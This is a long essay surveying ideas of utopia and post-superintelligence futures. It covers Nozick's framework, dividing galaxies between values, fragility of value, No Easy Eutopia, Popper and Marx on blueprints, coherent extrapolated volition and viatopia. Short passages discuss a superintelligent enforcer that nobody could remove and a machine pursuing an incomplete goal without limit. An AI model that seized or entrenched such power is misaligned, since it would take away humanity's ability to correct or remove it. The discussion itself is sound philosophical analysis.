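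This is a good reason to refuse a conqueror what he wants, but many decent people also care about communities they don't belong to. An abolitionist wants there to be no slaves anywhere, so a village without slaves would not satisfy him. A mother may want to live with her grown-up son, who has chosen a different community. Both are free, but she has still lost her life with him, which no community of her own could provide.

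Such losses might become common. A commenter on *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier*, a LessWrong post about giving each person their own utopia, doubts that anyone would spend long periods with ordinary people when they could have companions made to order. If that is right, the mother could lose friends as well as her son.

Other shared goods need a certain number of people rather than everyone. A language needs enough speakers to support novelists, and an orchestra needs players. If every enthusiast can have a private world with a perfect artificial orchestra, the few who want to play with other humans may not find enough to form one. Nozick's imagined worlds avoid this problem because people can create any companions they need, but he recognises that real communities may fail for lack of members.

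Places can't always be shared either. Several religions hold Jerusalem sacred, and there is only one Jerusalem. One of plex's ideas was to make three copies, give one to each group, and not tell anyone which was the original. The interviewer predicted that each group would then want all three.

### Who enforces the rules?

Nozick gives this job to a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. UniGov also runs children's classes and controls pollution. In the interview, plex goes furthest and gives the job to a single superintelligence. Without one, plex expects competition to favour whatever multiplies and seizes resources fastest, until little that people value is left. The superintelligence would allow almost anything that did not destroy other people's communities, but it would never let anyone create a dangerous rival. Plex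 also thinks most superintelligences people might build would destroy everything of value.

Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026) revisits Nozick in light of advanced AI. A section by Aaron Aggarwal describes two dangers, "monocultural takeover" and "meta-dystopian enclosure". An enforcer that is too weak may let one aggressive community absorb the rest. One strong enough to stop any community could also prevent everyone from leaving, and then nobody could remove it.

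Even a well-behaved enforcer would limit people's choice in one respect. As Bader points out, people can choose their own association but can't each choose the larger arrangement that contains it. Somebody who hates living under a superintelligence can move to an island without computers, but the superintelligence will still be watching for anyone who tries to build another superintelligence. The framework can't give her a world without such a guardian.

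### Dividing the galaxies

Creating one of Nozick's imagined worlds takes no resources, an assumption that *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) singles out as unrealistic. Real communities need land, energy and matter. A civilisation that could travel between the stars would have enormous amounts of them, but someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist would never have enough.

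Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the universe's resources between two kinds of values according to distance from Earth. Mundane values, such as raising children, partying at the weekend and having the admiration of one's peers, mostly concern life near Earth, and people can satisfy them with modest resources. For exotic values, such as maximising total well-being, twice as much matter is about twice as good, and a galaxy billions of light years away is as useful as a nearby one. So the nearest 1 per cent of resources could go to mundane values and the distant 99 per cent to exotic ones. Nardo estimates that each kind of value would then be about 99 per cent satisfied.

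Suppose instead that the two sides split everything, including Earth, in half. If half of Earth is worth half as much as all of it to the mundane side, each side gets 50 per cent of what it wants. A standard method in bargaining theory, the Nash solution, picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The product is 0.25 for the even split and about 0.98 for Nardo's division, so both sides should prefer Nardo's. The same division could come about through trade, or even through war if each side fought hardest for what it cared about most.

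Nardo imagines ten levels spreading outwards from Earth. The innermost is our world without extreme poverty or factory farming. At successive levels further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies, and live in virtual worlds. The outermost levels might contain vast numbers of tiny blissful minds, or matter arranged to serve some ideal that we would not recognise. Nardo would rather divide the universe by place than by date, because under a division by date somebody would eventually tell the people on Earth that their era was over and they must make way for something else.

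Nardo puts the chance of something like this at only about 5 per cent. One set of values might win outright, or people with what Keynes called relative needs might compete for stars. The division could also give each side the opposite of what it values, creating a hell at every level. Nardo cites a survey by the AI researcher Richard Ngo of how such reversals can happen.

*Stratified Utopia* also calls for firewalls to stop information from flowing inward from the outer levels, partly to preserve the character of life nearer Earth. This conflicts with the principle that children should know what else exists. A girl on the innermost level who never hears about the others can't choose to join them. Nozick listed that kind of ignorance among the ways real communities fall short of his model.

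Earth would be scarce no matter how many galaxies there were. In the interview, plex suggests that the people most attached to it might give up much larger shares of space to stay, and expects some to prefer one lifetime on Earth to a galaxy for a trillion years. An AI could work out a fair exchange from what people care about, without anyone buying or selling stars. Population growth would also need a rule, because if every new person received a full share, a group could claim most of the universe by having many children or copying itself. To prevent this, plex would have parents divide their own share among their children. That protects other families, but a child with nine siblings would start life with much less than an only child, through no choice of her own.

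The comment about made-to-order companions also suggests that a superintelligence could give everyone an equal amount of computing power, so nobody would have to bargain. This is simple and protects people who are bad at bargaining. But Nardo's arithmetic suggests many people would want to trade afterwards, because someone who wants a village on Earth has little use for her share of a distant galaxy.

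Trade works less well between people who want the same thing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Stratified Utopia* expects many rival ideals to compete for the distant galaxies. One person might want to fill them with simple minds in constant bliss, while another wants people with friendships and ambitions and thinks the simple minds would be barely better than empty space. They could each take half the galaxies or look for a compromise they both value. If one of them thought the other's minds would be suffering, she would not want them to exist in any galaxy, however distant.

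## Could a pleasant future still miss most of what matters?

If a galaxy of simple, blissful minds would be barely better than empty space, then a future can be full of pleasure and still be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky argued more broadly in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that any future whose goals do not come, in detail, from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost every human value except the dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. A second mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but does not care whether any of this has happened, so it becomes its own experience machine. A third, which he isn't sure is possible, makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Each mind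 lacks only one thing that people value, and he thinks each would create a future with nothing worth having. He allows that losing some other values would do much less damage.

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* uses a phone number to illustrate how a future could get most human values right and still miss most of what matters. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to her friend. But in many things, some parts matter more than others. Leaving the vanilla out of a cake makes it slightly worse, whereas without flour it wouldn't be a cake at all. We can't learn from the phone number analogy which human values are as essential as the flour.

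### A machine's goal and the worth of the result

Yudkowsky's examples rely on two independent claims. The first is that a powerful machine with an incomplete goal would create a world without whatever the goal left out. The second is that such a world would be worth almost nothing.

Suppose engineers build a machine to produce as much pleasure as possible but forget to include variety in its goal. Once it finds the experience that gives the most pleasure for the energy used, any other experience would waste energy, so it makes endless copies of that one. A machine with the same omission might still leave plenty of variety in the world if it only had to make people reasonably happy, or if it could not act without their consent. The danger comes when a goal leaves out something important and the machine pursues the rest without limit.

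The second claim is about ethics, and it would matter even if nobody built such a machine, because people could choose a repetitive future for themselves. Hedonists would reject it, since the future that Yudkowsky finds worthless is close to Karnofsky's world of constant pleasure. Non-hedonists could also think he exaggerates. A perfect afternoon repeated forever seems much worse than a varied life, but better than bare rock for whoever is enjoying it. The example without consciousness is more convincing, since it contains nobody for whom anything could be good.

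Yudkowsky expects some readers to call him narrow-minded for tying the future to human values. He replies that he would welcome a civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he fears that a machine without human values would make nothing so interesting and might fill the universe with paperclips. He argues that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, so nobody should expect such a universe unless someone who wants it works for it. This is a good answer to people who think that any intelligent successor would create something wonderful. It is less helpful for judging successors who shared our curiosity and affection but lacked, say, our sense of humour.

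### Common-sense utopia

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought and the philosopher William MacAskill, applies a similar idea to societies that people might choose freely. The essay is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, living on Earth or beyond it as they prefer. These people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and very little suffering remains among animals or digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future, which many readers would accept at once, might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

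To make that precise, they give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A person values anything in between by comparing having it for certain with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If she thinks common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future, its value for her is 0.3. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9.

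Anyone who puts common-sense utopia below 0.5 must therefore think that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. The paper acknowledges that this is not intuitively obvious. It adds that a person could consider the gamble more valuable and still think it would be very wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

### One serious mistake

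Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, the subjugation of women or some other great wrong, and often even the victims did not see it as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is no exception, and suggest that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. Opponents of abortion, environmentalists and socialists would each name a different catastrophe. These critics can't all be right, but their disagreement shows how easily a society could be doing something terrible without most of its members noticing.

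A rich and free society could make the same kind of mistake. It might treat digital minds as property that owners could run however they liked. If it gave them full voting rights instead, they might multiply until they controlled the government, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important.

Population raises a similar difficulty. If every happy life adds value, a society that stays in one solar system gives up nearly all the good it could have done, and the best use of its resources might be to support a vast number of modestly happy people. But on a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold takes value away, so the same vast population could be worse than no population at all.

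Another possible future is full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Hedonists and objective list theorists would each think the other's ideal future had lost almost everything of value. Space settlement is just as divisive. If the first settlers could claim whole galaxies, a few people might end up owning nearly everything. Some environmentalists would rather leave most of the universe untouched, which other people would consider an enormous waste.

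Impatience is a less obvious mistake. Suppose the decision-makers of 2100 count each year as 2 per cent less important than the one before. They would accept an improvement in the following year that cost half as much in every year from 2270 onwards, even if the losses continued for a million years and came to about half a million times the gain. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250, which is slightly too early for their example to work.)

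The people living in these futures might have no complaints. People who never exist can't object to that, and engineers could design digital workers to enjoy their servitude. The paper doesn't claim to know the right answer to any of these questions, and it suggests that often no choice would be safe on every reasonable moral view. Its list therefore shows how much a society could lose, but not how likely it is to choose wrongly.

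### Multiplying and adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how one flaw could do so much damage by treating the value of a future as the product of several factors. Suppose there are five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space, and each is at half its best level. If the factors multiply, the future has ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32 of the best possible value, or about 3 per cent. If they add, with each contributing up to a fifth of the total, the future has half of the best possible value.

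The two models differ even more when a single score is very low. In the paper's example, the six scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02.

In the paper's model, a future's score is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, and three in four score below 0.034. The paper defines the best feasible future as one at the top one-in-a-thousand mark, which scores about 0.48. Its stricter definition uses the top one in ten thousand, which scores about 0.64, and by that definition fewer than one future in a hundred would be mostly great. If we average the five factors instead of multiplying them, about six in ten would be mostly great. Someone can therefore accept every worry on the paper's list and still expect a mostly great future, if she thinks success in one area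 makes up for failure in another.

Which model is right probably depends on the factors. Consciousness seems to multiply, because a world of beautiful cities and brilliant discoveries may be worth nothing if nobody experiences them. But a society that ruins its forests doesn't make its people's friendships worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people whose lives go well except for severe depression or chronic pain may have a level of well-being closer to the average than to the best. This is plausible for depression, which can spoil a person's enjoyment of everything else. But a woman with chronic back pain may enjoy her grandchildren almost as much as she would without it.

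The product also depends on how finely we divide the factors. If we split the treatment of digital minds into their rights and their happiness, each at half its best level, the future's value falls from 1/32 to 1/64, though nothing in the world has changed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a blog post replying to the series, observes that with hundreds of factors the average future would be almost infinitely worse than the best, and concludes that improving the future could be astronomically more important than ensuring humanity's survival. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the model breaks down when it has too many factors.

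The factors are also unlikely to be independent. People who thought carefully about animals would probably think carefully about digital minds too. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would score 1/6 instead of 1/32. That is still well below half, so correlation weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

The same blog post objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which a civilisation spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative factors would not help, because two of them would multiply to a positive number. Adding the factors works better, since a great harm can then outweigh the goods. Moorhouse has said that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely.

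### Fussy and easygoing theories

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument does not depend on the product. They call a moral theory "easygoing" if a wide range of likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if very few do. Whether a theory is easygoing or fussy depends largely on whether it is bounded, meaning that it sets an upper limit on how valuable a world can be.

| Type of theory | What a mostly great future requires | Result |
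|---|---|---|
| No upper limit; value grows in proportion to resources | Nearly all reachable resources, put to almost the best possible use | Fussy |
| A limit on the value of the whole universe | The same in practice | Fussy |
| A low limit on the value humanity adds, with good and bad counted separately | Plenty of good and almost no bad | Fussy |
| A low limit on the value humanity adds, applied after subtracting bad from good | Enough good left over | Easygoing |

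Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, is of the first type. The paper estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. Even using every galaxy would not be enough if the best experiences are far better than most others that the same resources could support. The paper cites a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what a galaxy could support, because the respondents were guessing from memory about their own lives.

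An upper limit on value seems to help, because a society near the limit has little left to gain. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth curve of value against resources is almost straight, so twice the resources would again add about twice the value.

The limit could instead apply to the value that humanity adds, and be low enough that common-sense utopia gets more than halfway to it. Suppose a civilisation fills every galaxy with happy people, except for one star system where life is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. If good and bad have separate limits of 1 and −1, the good is close to 1, but that one star system brings the bad below −0.5. The total is below 0.5, so the future is not mostly great.

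If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable star system hardly matters. The authors accept that this theory is easygoing, but they think it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding a single common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. If the bad has no lower limit, the theory may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

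These are real problems, but the fussy theories have problems too. As the authors acknowledge, if value grows in proportion to resources, then a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Some readers will find that harder to believe than what easygoing theories imply about a million miserable galaxies, and they could reasonably keep an easygoing theory despite its faults.

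### Would reflection or trade close the gap?

Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people might aim at the best future in the same way in a companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

They doubt that most people would come to agree about what is best, and they compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People with very different outlooks all want health and money today, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a hedonist may want more bliss and her neighbour more knowledge.

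Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which might settle many disputes. But if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people who start with different values should end up with the same ones. Even two utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. The worry about strange moral truths is less convincing than the worry about differing values, because people sometimes follow a moral argument against their own interests, as Franklin did when he turned against slavery.

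Greater wealth might make people more generous, since a tenth yacht adds little to anyone's life. But billionaires currently give away about $50 billion a year, which by one calculation is only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. Rich people could also find new things to want, such as longer lives or more copies of themselves.

The authors are more hopeful about trade. Like Nardo, they suggest that people content with a common-sense utopia could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want as much well-being as possible. Two groups that both wanted the distant galaxies might still find something that pleases both, such as minds that are blissful and wise. People who seem similar can have the least to trade. For example, two people who worship rival gods can't satisfy each other with a single act of worship, but either could bargain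 with an environmentalist who mainly wants to protect a forest.

The reply to the series objects that moral trade matters only in a rather special situation, where a minority with significant power has the right moral views. That situation may be less special than it sounds, because Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind a minority that might be as small as one person in a million. But if only a few people held power, they could include no one from a group that small. A majority could also ban the things the group valued most.

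Threats are a further danger. A man who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them unless a neighbour who does care gives him what he wants. If suffering weighs more heavily than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

MacAskill once expected the future, if humanity survives, to achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. The arguments in the companion essay raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are one philosopher's judgment after weighing many considerations, and nobody could derive them from the essay alone.

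### Is the best future a sensible standard?

Any such percentage requires a best future to measure from. *No Easy Eutopia* acknowledges two difficulties with this in its footnotes. To say which futures are feasible, it relies on the probabilities that an imaginary observer, much better informed than anyone today, would assign to them. It also assumes that we can compare any two futures, which it calls "a very substantive assumption". Isaiah Berlin would probably have rejected this assumption. A future of contemplative monasteries may be neither better nor worse than a future of explorers, nor equally good. If many pairs of futures are like this, there may be no best one.

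Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a related complaint about longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. It draws on Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who ranks possible futures therefore has to guess what people will come to value and which ways of life will prove worth living. This is a good reason to distrust any detailed ranking, but it also means we can't tell whether common-sense utopia would come close to the best future.

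On an unbounded theory, the score also depends on the size of the reachable universe. If astronomers discovered that it was twice as large as they had thought, the score of common-sense utopia would fall by half, though its people would be just as happy and have no reason to be disappointed with their lives. Moorhouse made a similar point in April 2026 while answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He worried that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value sounds barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

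The low score is a problem only if people treat it as a reason to gamble with a future that is already good. A reader called Rafael agreed that the best futures are a narrow target but doubted that anyone should aim for them. He preferred to make society better at improving reliably, and cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement may lie in the opposite direction from the ideal. Moorhouse replied that he hopes both approaches recommend similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. MacAskill's own practical proposal, viatopia, is a temporary state from which society could guide itself further. But Gaus's point still matters whenever the two approaches conflict.

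Some conflicts between theories of value would be severe. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a safe option with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A riskier option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. Suppose eutopia is worth 1, extinction 0 and dystopia −1. On an unbounded theory that gives common-sense utopia almost no value, the safe option has an expected value of about 0.05 and the risky one 0.6. On a bounded theory that values common-sense utopia at 0.8, the safe option is better, at 0.77 to 0.6. If dystopia could be ten thousand times as bad as eutopia is good, the expected value of the risky option would fall to about −999.

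A person unsure which theory is right has to decide how much influence to give each one. The authors tentatively favour methods that give unbounded theories more influence when every option is better than extinction, because those theories imply that more is at stake. Critics can object that this rewards a theory for using large numbers. The authors mention that critics could press the objection by arguing that a supporter of an unbounded theory, before knowing what the universe is like, should care most about the possibility of a universe that can hold far more value than ours. On this argument, she should then accept little influence in a universe as limited as ours.

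The worry about digital minds doesn't depend on how we settle this. If a hundred billion happy people owned a trillion digital workers who were miserable and unable to say so, their society would be doing something terrible, however many galaxies were at stake.

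## Should anyone try to design utopia in advance?

A planner who designed that society before anyone had built a digital worker could easily have left such workers out. People living there might correct the mistake later if somebody noticed it and had the power to fix it. Karl Popper thought that blueprints make such corrections very difficult. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society to a plan, with piecemeal engineering, which deals with the most urgent evils by changing one institution at a time.

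Rebuilding a society takes many years and makes many people worse off, so Popper expected the planners to need great power and to stop listening to complaints. But they would need those complaints to learn that the plan was failing. If they reorganised the farms, schools and courts all at once and people went hungry, they could not easily tell which change was to blame. By the time they finished, a new generation might want a different society, and the sacrifices would have been for nothing. A government that introduces unemployment insurance can make mistakes too, but they do less damage, and the government can repeal the law.

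This argument is convincing against a plan that a government imposes on everyone at once. It is weaker against a community of volunteers, and weaker still against a book that describes a utopia. Some reforms also work only when made all at once, such as changing which side of the road a country drives on.

### Marx and Engels refuse to write recipes

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels objected even to writing down plans for an ideal society. They thought socialists needed a detailed account of what was wrong with capitalism but not of what should replace it, and Marx declined to write "recipes" for the "cook-shops of the future". Other socialists had written many such plans. Charles Fourier gave hour-by-hour work schedules for members of his ideal community, and Robert Owen specified cooling-off periods for couples seeking a divorce. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, Leopold rejects three arguments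 he finds in Marx and Engels against all such plans: that they are undemocratic, impossible and unnecessary.

The democratic argument is that a plan takes away the freedom of the people who will live under it. Engels wrote that a future generation would settle relations between the sexes for itself and "will not care a damn" what people in his day thought. Leopold replies that people can ignore a plan, just as a tourist who reads that no trip to Paris is complete without the Eiffel Tower can stay on the ground if he is afraid of heights. The comparison works as long as the planner has no power to enforce the plan. Fourier wanted people to follow his plan in every detail, and if he had governed a country, they would have had less choice than the tourist.

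Marx made the second argument in 1881, when Dutch socialists wanted a congress to discuss which laws to pass after taking power. He answered that this would depend entirely on circumstances nobody could yet know. Before 1789, he said, nobody in France had any idea how the middle class would put its demands into practice. Leopold accepts that accurate prediction is impossible but denies that this makes plans useless. People think about where they want to be in fifteen years, and their plans help guide their decisions even though they can't foresee a job offer or a death in the family. A description of utopia can also criticise the present or console people living through a bad time. But people can change their own plans every year, whereas a plan for society passes to people who didn't make it, so its usefulness depends on whether they can revise it.

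The third argument is that no one needs to design utopia because its design will emerge from history. Marx wrote that the old society was already pregnant with the new one, so workers needed only to deliver it, as a midwife delivers a baby she did not design. He saw worker-owned cooperatives as early signs of the new society. Leopold objects that Marx and Engels never identified what would give the new society a healthy form, as nature does for a baby, and that the history of capitalism since their deaths gives no reason to trust that anything will.

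Leopold thinks the refusal to plan was itself harmful. Revolutionaries set out to change everything without having thought much about institutions, and he finds it plausible that this contributed to some of the disasters of the twentieth century. Popper blamed blueprints for the same kind of disaster. They could both be right, because a movement can be certain about the society it wants and have no idea how its citizens will remove a bad official. Detailed plans for institutions, such as a procedure for removing officials, are much less dangerous than detailed plans for how everyone will spend their evenings.

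### The gulag beside Eden

The Czech novelist Milan Kundera, whom Carlsmith quotes, thought that totalitarian movements attract people with an old dream of a world where everyone lives in harmony, with one will and one faith. Once the dream starts to become real, some people stand in its way, so the rulers "must build a little gulag on the side of Eden". Kundera's remark applies to vague dreams too, so leaving out the details of a utopia would not protect anybody.

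Karnofsky suspects that utopia has a bad reputation partly because people fear this reasoning, in which the end justifies any means. He finds the fear hard to understand, because people with strong views about today's laws run the same risk, and many of them readily excuse wrongdoing for a good cause. He opposes such excuses in both cases.

He is right that the danger isn't confined to utopians, but utopians can claim much higher stakes than people in most political disputes, such as those about rent control. Suppose a man believes his movement could bring about a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people. If he multiplies the number of lives by the change in probability, raising the chance of that utopia by one in a million is worth as much as 100,000 good lives, and he may feel entitled to sacrifice a lot of people for it.

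Carlsmith replies that knowing roughly what is at stake is different from drawing up plans. He thinks people should leave the details of utopia mostly to a wiser and safer species and, for now, protect the chance that somebody will one day build it. This avoids committing anyone to a bad design, but it still leaves the zealot an excuse, because the zealot calculates only from how much is at stake and could do the same to justify preventing extinction. The best protection is a rule against killing or deceiving people for the sake of any forecast, whether of paradise or of doom.

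Dwelling on a better world may also harm the person who imagines it, as Yudkowsky warned in "Seduced by Imagination", one of the last posts in his series on fun theory. According to a LessWrong wiki summary reproduced by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination*, very specific pleasant scenarios can drain people's emotional energy, make them forget how little they know, and make their actual lives seem pale. Vague hopes may be better for a person's happiness, as long as they are justified. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky writes that he himself had to make a serious effort to resist the imagined world where science was secret.

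Some experimental evidence supports him. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, people prompted to fantasise about a future they wanted then had less energy, by physiological and behavioural measures, than people who had questioned the desired future or had negative or neutral fantasies. This seems to conflict with the evidence that imagining an ideal society motivates people to change their own, but in one of those studies the motivation depended on comparing the ideal with the present, which a pleasant fantasy leaves out. The energy experiments were also about people's own hopes, so they may not apply to hopes for a whole society. Someone who pictures a town without traffic and then looks at the traffic in their own town is probably at little risk of losing energy this way.

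### One step at a time

Several writers have proposed choosing a good way of proceeding instead of a destination. The simplest version is the step-by-step change that Karnofsky favours. He imagines that great emotional calm becomes easy to acquire and many people acquire it. Others then complain that the world is losing much of what made it interesting, and some of them decide not to follow. With this approach, nobody has to settle in advance how calm humanity ought to be. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a similar idea. In 2011 he coined the word "protopia" for a plausible and desirable future that arrives through small improvements.

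MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, compares solving problems one by one to a walker who always steps uphill. She will reach the top of the nearest hill, but it may be low, and she would have to go down before she could climb a higher one. He also thinks this method gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. Some people will want to speed up AI to cure diseases, others will want to slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and each group can say it is dealing with the most urgent problem.

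Gradual improvement also depends on being able to reverse changes. A person can try meditation and give it up, but no country can make everyone forget how to build a weapon, and latecomers may be unable to reclaim a galaxy from the people who settled it first. Karnofsky's method suits choices that individuals can make for themselves and later undo, but it is much less reassuring when a few people make irreversible choices for everybody.

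### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection" as a remedy for irreversible choices. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life is and work out what the most flourishing society would be before committing to one.

Someone would have to enforce a pause for debate, though. If one group could leave to settle the stars, or copy itself by the billion, it might decide the future while the others were still talking. An authority able to prevent this would be about as powerful as the enforcer of a framework utopia, and it might find reasons never to declare the debate over. The pause would also favor people who were happy to stay over those who wanted to leave.

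MacAskill now suggests that the reflection might not take long, because superintelligent machines could do a great deal of thinking quickly. That would speed up the arguments, but people also learn about ways of life by living them. Even if machines completed a thousand years' worth of debate in a week, we might still not know how children raised in a new kind of community would feel about it at forty.

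### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI should work out what people would conclude, without making them wait to reach the conclusion themselves. If a driver asks for the quickest route to the hospital without knowing that a bridge on it has collapsed, the driver in one sense wants a different route. The AI would interpret humanity's wishes for the future in the same way.

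Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that predicts what people alive today would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI then acts only as far as most of these improved people would want the same thing. Arbital recommends the idea only for developers who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated goal.

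LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: such a program would be immensely difficult to write, and people's values may not converge however much they learn. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think this lack of convergence is likely. Nearly everyone might still agree that humanity should survive but disagree about what should happen next. The AI would then prevent extinction and leave people to debate the rest.

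Leaving a question undecided can also favour one side. If the extrapolated people split evenly over whether to abolish factory farms, the farms stay open. These improved people may also want things that actual people would not, which is the same problem as with asking a planet-sized mind what is good for us.

Yudkowsky soon considered the paper out of date. He thought it had confused extrapolated volition as a starting point with extrapolated volition as a nice place to live. It is easier to defend as a starting point, because the extrapolated people could choose to replace the whole arrangement.

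### Viatopia

MacAskill's own proposal, which is less ambitious about machines, is to aim for viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers should make for before they know where to go next. In his essay, which also appeared as Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill thinks societies have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and arranging debates so that better arguments win.

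A footnote gives a stricter definition that doesn't fit this list well. It defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would qualify, since its expected value is 0.6, though MacAskill would presumably not accept that risk of extinction. A society certain to become a pleasant common-sense utopia would not qualify for anyone who valued that utopia at 0.3. For people who reject expected-value calculations, MacAskill offers another definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

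David Mathers, a reader of the forum version, asked why people who are bad at imagining utopia should be any better at imagining viatopia. One possible answer is that imagining viatopia requires less knowledge, just as a parent can know that her daughter should learn to read without knowing what career would suit her. Mathers also noted that the essay does not mention the concentration of wealth or power, a surprising omission, because a few people with nearly all the power could close off most futures for everyone else.

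Another reader, Simon, pointed out that people who believe in gradual improvement already want most of the goods on the list, and asked where the two approaches would lead to different actions. Simon also suggested that markets might be the best route to viatopia, with governments preventing any one company from controlling superintelligence, taxing activities that harm others, and letting people's choices shape the future. Ord replied that even when a market reaches a result that can't be improved for anyone without making somebody else worse off, one person might have a wonderful life while eight billion live in misery. Simon agreed that governments would also have to redistribute wealth. That requires deciding how much each person should start with, which is one of the oldest disagreements about what a good society is.

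### Who takes part, what can change and when it ends

The other proposals also need decisions of this kind before they can begin. Extrapolated volition consults the humans who exist now, so animals, future generations and digital minds count only as far as those humans would care about them. Consulting digital people too would require a rule for counting copies, which would settle part of what it means to be a person before the debate starts. If every copy had a vote, people could win elections by copying themselves. If all the copies shared one vote, two people who had been one person until a century ago, and now had nothing in common, would have half a vote each.

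The designers must also decide which rules people can change. MacAskill wants to keep options open, but he also wants viatopia's structures to be hard to overturn. Suppose a large majority votes to end the debate forever and make everyone a happy hermit. Allowing this would eliminate the other options, while forbidding it would prevent people from reconsidering the value of open debate. Yudkowsky's plan leaves more to the participants. In a message of June 2004, he wrote that humanity's extrapolated wishes could change the process used to work them out. That would allow people to correct the designers' mistakes. It could also make a mistake permanent if a small bias in the first version led to a larger one in the second.

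Someone then has to decide when the debate is over. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that perhaps it should never end, and that a society should treat every answer about how to live as provisional, even after aeons. The reader feared that a viatopia might otherwise settle for something that seemed magnificent to its people but was really narrow and pitiable. But some decisions can't be postponed. As soon as the first conscious digital worker exists, a court must decide whether its owner may switch it off, and waiting for philosophers to agree would leave the owner free to do so.

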